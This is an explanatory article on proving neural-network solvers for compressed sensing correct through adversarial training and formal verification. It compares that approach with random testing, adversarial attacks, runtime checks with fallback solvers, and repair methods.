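# Proving learned solvers correct by adversarial training and neural network verification

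## Learned solvers and the two-step method

A learned solver is a neural network trained to output the solution of a mathematical or computational problem in one pass. An ordinary solver follows a procedure that a person designed, typically repeating a step until the answer stops changing. A learned solver instead performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants come from training on examples. This is fast, but good performance on examples doesn't guarantee correct answers on untested inputs. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) provided that guarantee for one well-defined problem. They trained small networks on the hardest inputs that a search could find, then used an automated verifier to prove that each network answers correctly on every allowed input.

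Learned solvers are appealing mostly because they are fast. Many systems solve the same kind of problem repeatedly with slightly different data. A robot controller, for instance, computes the best torques for its joints at every new position. A network can learn the map from problem data to solution once and then reuse it. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) calls this approach "amortized" because it spreads the computation needed for optimisation over many solves. In one of its examples, a network handled a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. *Algebraformer* (2025) applies the idea to systems of linear equations, using a network that outputs the solution directly, without the usual iterations and matrix decompositions.

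*Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that learned methods perform well in experiments but that guarantees are hard to obtain. Researchers who want to prove that a learned method converges usually have to restrict what the network may predict.

### Compressed sensing and basis pursuit

Bunel and colleagues chose the problem of compressed sensing, which is rebuilding a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has values. It is useful when measurements are slow or expensive, as in magnetic resonance imaging or in cameras for light outside the visible range. *Compressed Sensing Makes Every Pixel Count*, from What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences, describes a single-pixel camera, built by Richard Baraniuk and Kevin Kelly at Rice University, that produced a 64 × 64 image (4,096 pixels) from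 1,600 measurements.

In symbols, the signal is a vector x of n numbers, and a sensing matrix A turns it into m measurements, y = Ax, with m smaller than n. Take a signal of three numbers and two measurements:

y₁ = x₁ + x₃

y₂ = x₂ + x₃

Suppose both measurements are 0.6. The signal (0.6 − t, 0.6 − t, t) fits them for every value of t, so the measurements alone do not determine the signal. Suppose we also know that only one of the three numbers is non-zero. Setting t = 0 gives (0.6, 0.6, 0), which has two non-zero entries. Setting t = 0.6 gives (0, 0, 0.6), which has one, and every other t gives three, so the signal must be (0, 0, 0.6).

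A signal with few non-zero entries is sparse, and the set of positions where it is non-zero is its support, here just position 3. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) shows why sparsity can make the signal unique. Suppose two different signals, each with at most l non-zero entries, gave the same measurements. Their difference would have at most 2l non-zero entries, and A would map it to zero. This requires some set of 2l columns of A to be linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. If no such set exists, the sparse signal is unique. In the example l is 1, and no two of the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) lie along the same line, so the sparse signal is unique.

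Knowing that a unique answer exists does not help much in finding it. The obvious method is to try every support. This is feasible with 50 positions and 5 non-zero entries, which give about 2.1 million supports, but not with 1,000 positions and 50 non-zero entries, which give around 10⁸⁵. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an algorithm that is both exact and fast on all instances.

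Basis pursuit is the usual way round this. Among all signals that fit the measurements, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, instead of the one with the fewest non-zero entries. This change makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Each entry xᵢ gets an extra variable uᵢ with −uᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, and the program minimises the sum of the uᵢ. In the example, the sum of absolute values is 2|0.6 − t| + |t|, which is smallest at t = 0.6, so basis pursuit finds the right signal.

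Basis pursuit does not always recover the sparsest signal. If the third entry has a weaker effect, so that y₁ = x₁ + 0.4x₃ and y₂ = x₂ + 0.4x₃, the signal (0, 0, 0.6) produces the measurements 0.24 and 0.24. It is still the only signal with a single non-zero entry that fits them. But basis pursuit wrongly returns (0.24, 0.24, 0), which also fits, because its absolute values sum to 0.48, compared with 0.6 for the true signal.

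Much of the theory of compressed sensing therefore concerns when basis pursuit recovers the correct signal. Candès and Tao proved that it recovers every sufficiently sparse signal if the columns in every small set of columns of A are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. They estimate that this condition is roughly three times as strict as the one for uniqueness. Candès and Wakin (2008) point out in *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling* that the guarantee is deterministic once a matrix meets a condition of this kind. Random matrices meet it with overwhelming probability if the number of measurements is at least some constant times l·log(n/l).

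These results are strong, but each applies only to a particular formulation. For example, a user might also know that every non-zero entry lies between 0.5 and 1, which would rule out (0.24, 0.24, 0). Basis pursuit cannot use this fact, because a linear program cannot handle the gap between zero and 0.5. If some of the sensors are cheap and report only whether a measurement is above or below a threshold, the measurements are no longer a linear function of the signal, and someone has to design a new convex approximation and prove when it works. Bunel and colleagues call this "onerous", and it is their second reason, after speed, for wanting a learned solver. Training a network for the new variant doesn't require a new algorithm; it mostly means generating different training data, although someone still has to adapt the verifier.

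### Networks, tests and proofs

The network takes the measurements y and returns n raw numbers, or logits, one for each position in the signal, rather than the signal itself. A positive logit means the network predicts a non-zero value at that position, and a negative one means it predicts zero. This is enough to recover the signal, because once the support (the set of non-zero positions) is known, solving ordinary linear equations gives the values.

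The networks are of the ReLU type. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, that is, max(0, z). Units sit in layers, each feeding the next, and the final layer leaves out the cut-off at zero so that logits can take either sign. For the three-number example, with one non-zero entry between 0.5 and 1, a single ReLU unit is enough and the network fits on four lines:

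h = max(0, y₁ − y₂)

z₁ = y₁ − y₂ − 0.25

z₂ = y₂ − y₁ − 0.25

z₃ = y₁ − h − 0.25

With measurements of 0.6 and 0.6, h is 0 and the logits are −0.25, −0.25 and 0.35, so the network correctly picks position 3. The weights and constants here were easy to choose by hand, but in a larger network, training sets them. A program starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly measures the error on examples with a loss function and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It does this many thousands of times.

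Testing means running the finished network on examples and counting the right answers, while verification means proving a statement about a whole set of inputs at once. For the network above, the proof covers infinitely many signals in three cases, one for each position of the non-zero entry. If the non-zero entry is in position 3 and has value a, both measurements equal a, so h = 0, z₃ = a − 0.25, and the other two logits are −0.25. Since a is at least 0.5, z₃ is at least 0.25, and all three signs are right for every allowed a. The cases for positions 1 and 2 work the same way.

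If the constant in the last line is changed from 0.25 to 0.55, the network still passes tests with a = 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. At a = 0.52, however, z₃ is −0.03 and the network misses the signal. That input is a counterexample, an allowed input that breaks the required property. A verifier has to determine whether any counterexample exists. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verifiers in practice search for a counterexample, and the property counts as proved when the search establishes that none exists.

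We can't verify a network by running it on every input, because there are far too many, even when computers' limited precision makes the number finite. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes how verifiers instead represent an infinite set of inputs with a compact data structure, such as a range for each number, and pass that representation through the network. The ReLU units make this difficult. Each is either on or off, and once every unit's state is fixed the whole network is one linear function, but k units can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states. Verification is NP-hard in general, although *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid recent advances in the size of network that verifiers can handle.

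### The two steps

Bunel and colleagues build each solver for a fixed signal length n, number of measurements m, exact number l of non-zero entries, and smallest non-zero value ε. The non-zero entries may range from ε to 1.

The first step, adversarial training, takes as input that setting, a sensing matrix A, and a network with arbitrary starting parameters. The program generates its own training data by picking a sparse signal and multiplying it by A to get the measurements. The signal's support is the correct output, so no classical solver is needed to supply answers. In each round, a search looks for a signal on which the current network performs badly, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that signal. If the measuring device leaves the choice of A open, training can adjust A too. The step outputs the parameters and the matrix, which stay fixed from then on.

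The second step, verification, takes as input the fixed network, the matrix and the same description of allowed signals. For each position, the verifier tries to prove that the logit is positive for every allowed signal that is non-zero there, and negative for every allowed signal that is zero there. That makes two statements per position, or 100 for a signal of length 50. The verifier computes guaranteed bounds on a logit over a set of signals. If the bounds are too loose to decide the sign, it splits the set and tries again on the parts. If it finishes in the time available, it returns a proof or a counterexample.

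Training alone cannot provide the guarantee because its search for bad signals is a heuristic. The loss, as a function of the signal, has many separate peaks, and a search that climbs one of them may miss a higher one. A search that stops finding errors is therefore encouraging, but it does not prove that there are none. Verification alone is not enough either, because it does not improve the network. If the network makes an error anywhere in the allowed set, a verifier can at best exhibit it, and fixing it takes more training. Even a correct network may be too complicated to verify in reasonable time, so Bunel and colleagues kept their networks simple and added a term to the training loss that favours networks a verifier can handle.

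The verified network runs quickly. For one network trained on signals of length 50, finding the support took 0.27 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 2.1 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with a reported time of seconds for traditional solvers. The proof took between seconds and hours, but each network needs it only once. It applies only to that network with that matrix. A new matrix or signal length requires training and verifying again, whereas basis pursuit would run unchanged. The method makes most sense for a device that measures many signals in the same way and needs each answer quickly.

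### Systems that are correct by construction

Most other ways to get guaranteed answers with a neural network avoid verifying the network. The oldest is to put the network inside an exact solver. *G-RRM* (Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026) starts with a network that correctly fills in 91.1% of 9 × 9 Sudoku grids on its own but cannot certify any of them. It uses the network's predictions only to decide which digits an exact solver should try first. The solver can still reach every possible grid, so a bad hint can slow it down but can't make its answer wrong. With these hints, plain backtracking search ran 33.3 times faster at the median, and Glucose, a modern solver for logical formulas, ran 1.7 times faster. CaDiCaL, another modern solver, showed no significant speedup.

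Selsam and Bjørner (2019), in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, did something similar for general logic problems. Their modified version of the solver MiniSat solved 10% more competition problems within the time limit. By contrast, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, note that networks that predict the answers to such problems directly offer no solid guarantee.

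Another approach uses the network to search for an algorithm and then discards the network. AlphaTensor (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*) plays a game whose rules guarantee that every completed round gives a valid method for multiplying matrices. It found one that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic modulo 2. AlphaDev, its counterpart for sorting (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*), scores each candidate program by running it on test sequences, so the check comes from outside the rules of the game. *NeuralCert* (Roeling, 2026) goes further in this direction by leaving the network's search unrestricted and using a separate procedure to certify each mathematical construction it finds.

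In all these systems the network can be wrong without harm, because another component ensures that the final answer is correct. The two-step method has no such component, so the network itself must be proved correct. In sparse recovery with plain linear measurements, a user could instead check each proposed support by solving for the values and comparing Ax with y, but if the check fails, the user has to start a slower solver. A verified network never needs this fallback, which matters if the answer has to arrive within a fixed time.

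Bunel and colleagues claim that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to have an automated verifier produce the entire correctness proof for networks trained directly on a precise computational task, without an architecture that guarantees correctness. They do not claim to be the first to verify networks over all inputs of interest, since *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) had already done that for outputs within a tolerance.

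## Why high test accuracy does not show that a solver is correct

Even a large number of tests cannot establish that a network is correct, so we need a proof. Tests do give some information, and for random tests we can calculate exactly how much.

### Random tests with no errors

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, and we test it on N inputs drawn independently at random. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ᴺ. If it does pass them all, we rule out values of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/N. So if the network passes all N tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 3/N.

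For 10,000 clean tests, the bound on the error rate is 0.03%, which would be very good for most uses of machine learning. But a signal of length 50 with five non-zero entries has 2,118,760 possible supports. If the tests draw each support with equal probability, an error rate of 0.03% allows about 636 supports on which the network always fails. If the network fails only for some values of the non-zero entries, many more supports could be affected. For example, if it fails on 1% of the signals with each affected support, the same bound allows about 63,600 of them.

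Lowering the bound to the share of a single support takes about 6.4 million tests without an error. That is feasible for a network that takes 0.27 milliseconds per answer, and testing every support once would take under ten minutes. But each support covers infinitely many signals, since each of the five values can lie anywhere between ε and 1, so a correct answer for one set of values doesn't show that the network is correct for the others.

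The 3/N rule also holds only if nobody used the tests to choose the network. If a developer trains 20 networks that each fail on 0.03% of inputs, and tests each one on 10,000 fresh inputs, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes without an error. Choosing that network and reporting its error-free result would be misleading.

### Tests come from one distribution

Even a very tight bound on the error rate applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. A solver is supposed to be correct on every input, and users may give it inputs from a quite different distribution. For example, a measuring device might measure signals with the same few hundred supports over and over. If the network fails on one of these supports, the user will see errors repeatedly, even though the error rate on the test distribution is below 0.03%.

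Tests drawn uniformly can also miss the hard inputs almost entirely. Bunel and colleagues found that the signals their networks handled worst tended to be "corners", where every non-zero entry is either ε or 1. If a test draws the five non-zero entries uniformly, the chance that all five fall within 1% of the range from either end is 0.02⁵, about three in a billion. Ten thousand such tests will almost certainly contain no signal near a corner.

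This problem also affects algorithms that don't use neural networks. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, warns that designing an algorithm for good average performance can encourage "overfitting" it to one assumption about the inputs. The risk is greater with learned solvers because the same program often generates both the training data and the tests.

For some problems, even a fair test set is hard to produce. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, describe two ways to generate data for NP-hard problems, each with a drawback. A program can construct instances whose answers it knows in advance, which is quick but leaves out some kinds of instance. Or it can generate instances freely and find the answers with an exact solver, which is so slow that the sample stays small. They cite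 a theoretical result by Yehuda and colleagues (2020) that any efficient generator of exactly labelled data covers only a strictly easier part of an NP-hard problem. Sparse recovery does not have this difficulty, because a generator that starts from the signal can produce every allowed input together with its answer.

In power grids, a learned solver's worst error can be far larger than its average error. Grid operators solve a problem called economic dispatch, deciding how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. A proposed plan is usually measured by its optimality gap, the amount by which its cost exceeds the lowest possible cost. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) reports that learned solvers reach average gaps below 1% on large grids, while their worst gaps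 can exceed 100%. The evidence for the worst case comes from *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), where the search covered only the range of demands that the training data came from, so these failures don't depend on unusual inputs.

Better reporting helps a little. *PGLearn* (2025), a toolkit for learned power-grid solvers, recommends reporting maximum errors as well as averages. It also warns against judging a solution by its optimality gap alone, since predicted solutions often break the constraints and can look cheap as a result. But the maximum error on a test set doesn't limit how large the error can be on untested inputs.

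### Deliberate searches for errors

A more demanding test is to search for inputs on which this network does badly. This search, called an attack, usually starts from some input and repeatedly adjusts it to make the network's answer worse.

Geisler and colleagues applied adversarial attacks to learned solvers for combinatorial problems, including NeuroSAT, a 2019 network that predicts whether a logical formula is satisfiable. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of literals (variables or negated variables). The formula is true when every clause has at least one true literal.

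Someone attacking a solver needs to know the right answer after changing the problem, but running an exact solver after every change would be far too slow. Geisler and colleagues instead found edits that don't change whether a formula is satisfiable. If they know an assignment that satisfies a formula, they can add and delete literals as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the assignment makes true, because the assignment then still satisfies the formula. An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable if they add clauses, or if they delete literals but leave at least one in each clause.

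They allowed the attack to change up to 5% of the literals, or to add 25% more clauses to an unsatisfiable formula. For comparison they made random edits of the same size. They also tried adversarial fine-tuning, which here meant ten more passes through the training data with some attacked formulas mixed in. NeuroSAT's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Formula size | Test inputs | Ordinary training | With adversarial fine-tuning |
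|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | Unchanged | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 variables | Random edits | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| 10–40 variables | Attack | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 variables | Unchanged | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 variables | Random edits | 78.6 | 80.8 |
| 50–100 variables | Attack | 39.4 | 44.4 |

Half the formulas are satisfiable, so guessing would score 50%. Random edits barely lowered NeuroSAT's accuracy, so a tester who relied on them would have judged it fairly robust. The adversarial attack lowered accuracy mostly on satisfiable formulas, where it could push accuracy below 20%. Changing 0.2% of the literals was enough to make NeuroSAT misclassify more than half of these formulas.

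Geisler and colleagues also attacked two networks for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. They added five cities at positions where they could prove how the shortest tour would change. The proof requires that inserting the new city between two neighbours on the old tour adds less distance than inserting it between any other pair of cities. One network predicts whether a tour below a given length exists. When such a tour did exist, the attack made the network answer wrongly in most cases. The other network predicts the tour itself. After the attack, its tours were over 2% longer than the shortest ones, about the same gap as a simple hand-written rule leaves on ordinary instances.

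These networks are old, and even without an attack they were wrong on at least a tenth of the formulas in the table. The experiments are better evidence that random testing misses weaknesses than that every learned solver has them. The small benefit from fine-tuning is also weak evidence about adversarial training in general, because the fine-tuning was brief and Geisler and colleagues suspect that the network wasn't expressive enough to do much better. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes several newer methods for generating hard instances, including one that lowers the cost of part of a problem so that the optimal cost can't increase. It also describes a method that defends a solver by combining several networks.

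A more recent attack targets a network that solves alternating-current power flow, the equations that determine the voltages in a grid from the power entering and leaving it. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, trained a published network design with about 7.5 million parameters on 48,600 solved cases for a small test grid with 14 buses (the points where generators, loads and lines connect). An optimiser then searched for inputs that maximised the difference between the network's output and a solution of the equations. It found voltage errors of up to 0.08 per-unit, or 8% of the nominal voltage, and errors of up to 3.4 per-unit in reactive power, the part that flows back and forth and helps maintain voltage.

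Parker's second experiment is closer to what a grid operator would worry about. Starting from one of ten training cases, the optimiser searched for the smallest input change for which the network predicts an acceptable voltage at a chosen bus (at least 0.94) but the equations give 0.90 or less. It found such a change in 65 of 90 attempts. Most of these changes altered only two or three inputs, and one changed only the voltage at a single bus, by 0.04.

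The equations can have more than one solution, so a large difference doesn't always mean that the network is wrong. Parker therefore measured how badly the network's outputs violated the balance of power, and found violations several times larger than on the training data. A bigger limitation is that the network did not do well on the test set, which included grids with lines out of service. Its average loss there was higher than on the adversarial inputs. So Parker's result shows that large errors can occur very close to training data, but not that they occurred despite a high test score. The search also kept all demands fixed and found only local maxima, so worse inputs probably exist.

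### When an attack finds nothing

A network trained on the hardest inputs an attack can find will usually survive that attack, and an artificial example shows how little this may prove. Suppose position 3 of a signal has a non-zero value a between 0.5 and 1, so that its logit should be positive, and suppose the network computes

z₃ = 0.2 − max(0, 0.3 − 1000·|a − 0.75|)

A few ReLU units can compute this, since |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u). The logit is 0.2 nearly everywhere, but it drops to −0.1 at a = 0.75. The slope is zero unless a is within 0.0003 of 0.75, so an attack that follows the slope gets no guidance outside that range. A random start has a 0.0012 probability of falling within it, so a thousand starts would find the error about 70% of the time. But if the dip appears only when all five non-zero values of a signal are that close to 0.75, the probability per start falls to about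 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and no realistic number of restarts would help.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this function, but Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, deliberately trained networks to have hidden errors. To test whether verifiers wrongly approve bad networks, they needed errors that an attack wouldn't reveal first. They built 26 small networks, each taking between 10 and 75 numbers as input, and planted errors at ten inputs in each. One part of the training loss rewarded a wrong answer at those inputs, by a narrow margin. The other part, adversarial training, trained the network to answer correctly on whatever inputs an attack found.

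All 260 planted inputs became errors. Zhou and colleagues attacked the networks with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and also with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. These attacks found 54 of the errors and missed the other 206. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted errors lay very near inputs that the network got right, at average distances of 0.00026 and 0.00073 on inputs that ranged from −1 to 1. This shows that a network can pass very heavy attacks after adversarial training and still be wrong at a known input, though it doesn't show how often such errors arise by accident.

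Chen and colleagues attacked learned solvers in which nobody had planted anything. The solvers handled a simplified form of power flow, and the attack used 200 parallel threads. On smaller grids, they could compare the attack with an exact search that proves it has found the worst input. On a grid with 118 buses, with total demand varying by up to 20%, the attack found an optimality gap of $6,049. The exact search took about a minute and found a gap of $69,109, more than eleven times as large.

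The attack did better on a 300-bus grid with demand varying by 1%, where it came within 0.4% of the true worst case in 7 seconds, compared with 166 seconds for the exact search. On a 1,354-bus grid, it found worse inputs in about a minute than the exact search did in six hours. So attacks are often the best way to find errors, but an attack alone can't show whether it has come close to the worst one. An exact search doesn't help much either if it runs out of time. On the 300-bus grid, it proved a worst gap of about $651,000 for demand variations of up to 5%. With variations of up to 10%, it had found a gap of only $597,000 when it reached the time limit, even though the wider range contains every input in the narrower one.

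### Checking each answer as it arrives

In many applications, a learned solver's errors probably don't matter much, because its answers are easy to check. A wrong answer does no harm if the system detects it and calls a reliable solver instead.

In sparse recovery, the check compares Ax with y. In the earlier three-number example, both measurements are 0.6. If a network wrongly proposes position 1, its proposal fails the check because the second measurement would have to be zero. Position 3 passes because a value of 0.6 there fits both measurements. For a signal with five non-zero entries and 30 measurements, the check fits five unknowns to 30 equations, which takes very little time.

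An answer that passes the check is certain to be right only if no other allowed signal fits the same measurements. With plain linear measurements, this is guaranteed if every set of 2l columns of A is linearly independent. Random matrices with at least 2l rows almost always have this property, but confirming it directly for n = 50 and l = 5 would require checking about 10 billion sets of columns. The condition no longer applies when each measurement shows only whether a value is above or below a threshold. The user can still solve a small linear program to test whether a proposed support is consistent with the measurements, but a different support might be consistent too.

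Proving in advance that the measurements always determine the support removes this doubt. If they did not determine it, no network could be correct on every allowed signal, because some two allowed signals with different supports would give the same measurements. The network would return the same answer for both and be wrong on at least one.

For optimisation problems, the difficulty is checking that an answer is the best one without already knowing the best one. Klamkin and colleagues do this with duality, a way of proving a lower limit on the cost. Consider two generators. The first can produce up to 100 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, the second up to 100 megawatts at $50, and demand for the hour is 150 megawatts. A network proposes running them at 98 and 52 megawatts, which costs $4,560. To see how good this is, pick any price λ. Every plan that meets demand has p₁ + p₂ = 150, so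 its cost can be written as

20p₁ + 50p₂ = 150λ + (20 − λ)p₁ + (50 − λ)p₂

With λ = 49, the second term on the right is at least −29 × 100 = −2,900 and the third is at least zero. So every possible plan costs at least 7,350 − 2,900 = $4,450, and the proposed plan is at most $110, or 2.5%, above the best. The best plan uses 100 and 50 megawatts and costs $4,500, so the true gap is 1.3%. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, but some give a tighter one. For example, λ = 49.5 lowers the certified gap to 1.9%.

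Their hybrid solver uses one network to propose a plan and a second to propose the prices. Built-in steps guarantee that each network's output satisfies the constraints of its own problem. If the certified gap is within a tolerance that the user sets, the solver returns the plan. Otherwise it solves the problem from scratch with a classical method. Either way the user gets a plan within the tolerance, and badly trained networks only make the system slower.

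Klamkin and colleagues tested this on 240,000 unseen demand patterns for each of three large grids. On the largest, with 9,241 buses, the classical solver needed 711 seconds on 24 processors. With networks trained for a tolerance of 1%, the hybrid solver was 925 times faster at that tolerance and 1,113 times faster at 2%. At 2%, it was about as fast as the networks alone, so hardly any patterns can have needed the classical solver. The speed-up depends heavily on the tolerance. On the smallest grid, with networks also trained for 1%, the hybrid solver was about 1,780 times faster at 1% but only 1.9 times faster at 0.5%, because far more patterns went to the classical solver at the stricter tolerance.

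Klamkin and colleagues argue that using verification to decide whether to adopt a learned solver is "overly pessimistic", since a few terrible inputs would rule out a network that is excellent on nearly everything. This seems fair for economic dispatch, where small optimality gaps are acceptable and nobody expects a network to be exactly optimal everywhere. The argument is weaker for sparse recovery, where a network can be right on every allowed input and the verifier can then report no failures.

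### Repairing answers

Another option is to correct a faulty answer instead of discarding it. *FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025) adds up the squares of the amounts by which a network's output breaks each constraint, then adjusts the output step by step to shrink this total. Training includes this repair, so the network learns to produce outputs that need little correction. The method provably works if the total varies smoothly and, roughly, has zero slope only where it is as small as possible, which prevents the repair from getting stuck. Each step then multiplies the total by at most a fixed factor below 1. If that factor is 0.9, about 130 steps reduce the total a millionfold.

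Nguyen and Donti tested FSNet on problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints, using 2,000 test instances of each type. It left almost no constraint violations. On convex problems, where a classical solver can find the true optimum, its objective values were on average less than 0.2% above that optimum. It was 30 to 1,000 times faster than classical solvers on batches of these problems, although a specialised solver was faster on single quadratic programs. On two types of non-convex problem, its answers were better than those of the classical solver, which finds only local optima there.

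FSNet guarantees under these conditions that an answer satisfies the constraints, but not that it is the best answer. This would be a serious problem in sparse recovery, because many signals satisfy Ax = y. In the three-number example, a repair could easily end at (0.6, 0.6, 0), which fits both measurements but is wrong. Adding sparsity as a constraint doesn't easily fix this, since the number of non-zero entries changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient to guide the repair.

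### When a proof in advance is worth having

Checking a learned solver's answers and falling back on a classical solver works well when the check takes little computation, the classical solver is reliable, and an occasional delay does no harm. A planning study that runs 240,000 scenarios overnight meets all these conditions. In the timings on the largest grid, the classical solver averages about 70 milliseconds of processor time per pattern, so a handful of fallbacks would not noticeably delay the study.

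However, a large average speed-up is not enough for a device that must respond within a fixed time, because some queries still have to wait for the classical solver. The number of these queries is hard to predict because it depends on the inputs. If conditions change and the network starts failing often, many queries may go to the slow solver at once, possibly when quick answers matter most. A verified network avoids these delays because it does not need the classical solver as a fallback.

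Falling back on basis pursuit could also replace one wrong answer with another. For signals of length 30 with 15 measurements and five non-zero entries, Bunel and colleagues proved a network correct and also found an allowed signal that basis pursuit gets wrong. Trying all 142,506 possible sets of non-zero positions would always work at this size, but it would be much slower.

When a network classifies a formula as unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment works, there is no known short check that covers every formula, and confirming the answer may take as long as solving the problem. An answer of "satisfiable" is easier to confirm if the network also supplies an assignment, because anyone can try it.

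A proof covers only the inputs it was stated for. If a signal has six non-zero entries, a proof for signals with five gives no assurance about the network's answer, but comparing Ax with y would usually reveal an error. A device with enough time could reasonably run this check even on a verified network.

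## Stating correctness for every input

To prove a solver correct, a verifier needs a specification that defines correctness for every input. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the usual form of specification, which pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. The network satisfies the specification if the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition.

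Sparse recovery needs two small adjustments to fit this form. The network takes measurements as input, but the signals are easier to describe, so Bunel and colleagues write each logit as a function of the signal x. This in effect makes multiplication by A an extra first layer of the network. The correct answer also varies from signal to signal, but the output condition can involve only the logits, so they state separate properties for each position in the signal.

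### Allowed signals and required signs

As before, an allowed signal x has exactly l non-zero entries, each between ε and 1. In symbols, the two properties for each position i are:

- If x is allowed and xᵢ ≥ ε, then zᵢ > 0.
- If x is allowed and xᵢ = 0, then zᵢ < 0.

No entry can lie between 0 and ε, so for each position, exactly one of these properties applies to any given allowed signal. Together, the properties specify the sign of all n logits, and a logit of exactly zero counts as a failure. With n = 50 and l = 5, a given position belongs to 211,876 of the possible supports and is missing from the other 1,906,884.

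The gap between 0 and ε is needed because a ReLU network is continuous, so nearly equal measurements produce nearly equal logits. In the earlier three-number example, a value a in position 1 gives the measurements (a, 0), and the same value in position 2 gives (0, a). Both approach (0, 0) as a shrinks. The logit z₁ must be positive for position 1 and negative for position 2, so it must also approach zero. If a could be arbitrarily small, no network could keep z₁ a fixed distance from zero, and a verifier needs some distance because its bounds are slightly loose. With a at least 0.5, the two sets of measurements stay apart, and the small network from that example keeps every logit at least 0.25 from zero.

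### From the support to the signal

The two properties concern only the support, and the user still has to solve linear equations for the values. If A_S is the matrix made of the l columns of A that belong to the support, the solution is

x_S = (A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹A_Sᵀy

The inverse exists only if the chosen columns are linearly independent, and the two properties don't guarantee this. Suppose a signal has three entries, exactly two of them non-zero and between 0.5 and 1, and the measurements are

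y₁ = x₁ + 3x₂

y₂ = x₃

Each support then produces its own range of measurements:

| Support | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 to 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 1 |

The ranges don't overlap, so a small ReLU network can identify the support of every allowed signal. But the first two columns of A, (1, 0) and (3, 0), are parallel, so the signals (0.75, 0.75, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) both give the measurements (3, 0), and no solver can tell which signal produced them.

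A guarantee for the whole signal therefore also requires checking that every set of l columns is independent. For n = 50 and l = 5, this takes about 2.1 million small calculations, which is feasible. A random matrix with at least 2l rows passes with probability one, a fact that *Distributed Compressive Sensing* (2009) uses in a proof. This doesn't directly cover a matrix that training has adjusted, so the check is more useful for trained matrices.

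### What a proof implies about the measurements

A proof of the sign properties also shows, without requiring an analysis of A, that the support is identifiable, meaning that the measurements always determine it. If two allowed signals with different supports gave the same measurements, no network could be right on both.

*Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) states the classical uniqueness theorem in terms of the spark of A, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. The theorem requires the spark to be greater than 2l.

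In the two-measurement example above, the spark is 2, while the classical theorem requires more than 4. The supports are still identifiable because the limits of 0.5 and 1 keep the ranges apart. The classical theorem also covers signals with negative, tiny and huge entries, so it needs a stronger condition on the matrix. A network proof can succeed with a matrix that fails this condition, but it covers only the supports of the allowed signals.

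When a verifier finds a counterexample, the network may need more training. But if another allowed signal with a different support gives the same measurements, training won't help, and the user needs a different matrix or tighter limits on the signals.

The same argument works when some measurements reveal only whether a value is above or below a threshold. It doesn't extend to the signal's exact values, since 0.6 and 0.7 in the same position may give identical readings. In that setting, Bunel and colleagues therefore aim to recover only the support, not the full signal.

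### What the specification assumes

The number of non-zero entries, l, must be known exactly. In the original three-number example, (0, 0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6, 0) give the same measurements, so no network could satisfy a specification that allowed signals with either one or two non-zero entries. Basis pursuit doesn't need l.

All non-zero entries must be positive and at least ε. If position 1 holds 0.2, the small network for that example returns the logits −0.05, −0.45 and −0.25, so its predicted support is empty. This error is easy to notice because the proof implies that an allowed signal always produces exactly l positive logits, so any other number means an assumption has failed. However, getting exactly l positive logits is not evidence that the assumptions hold.

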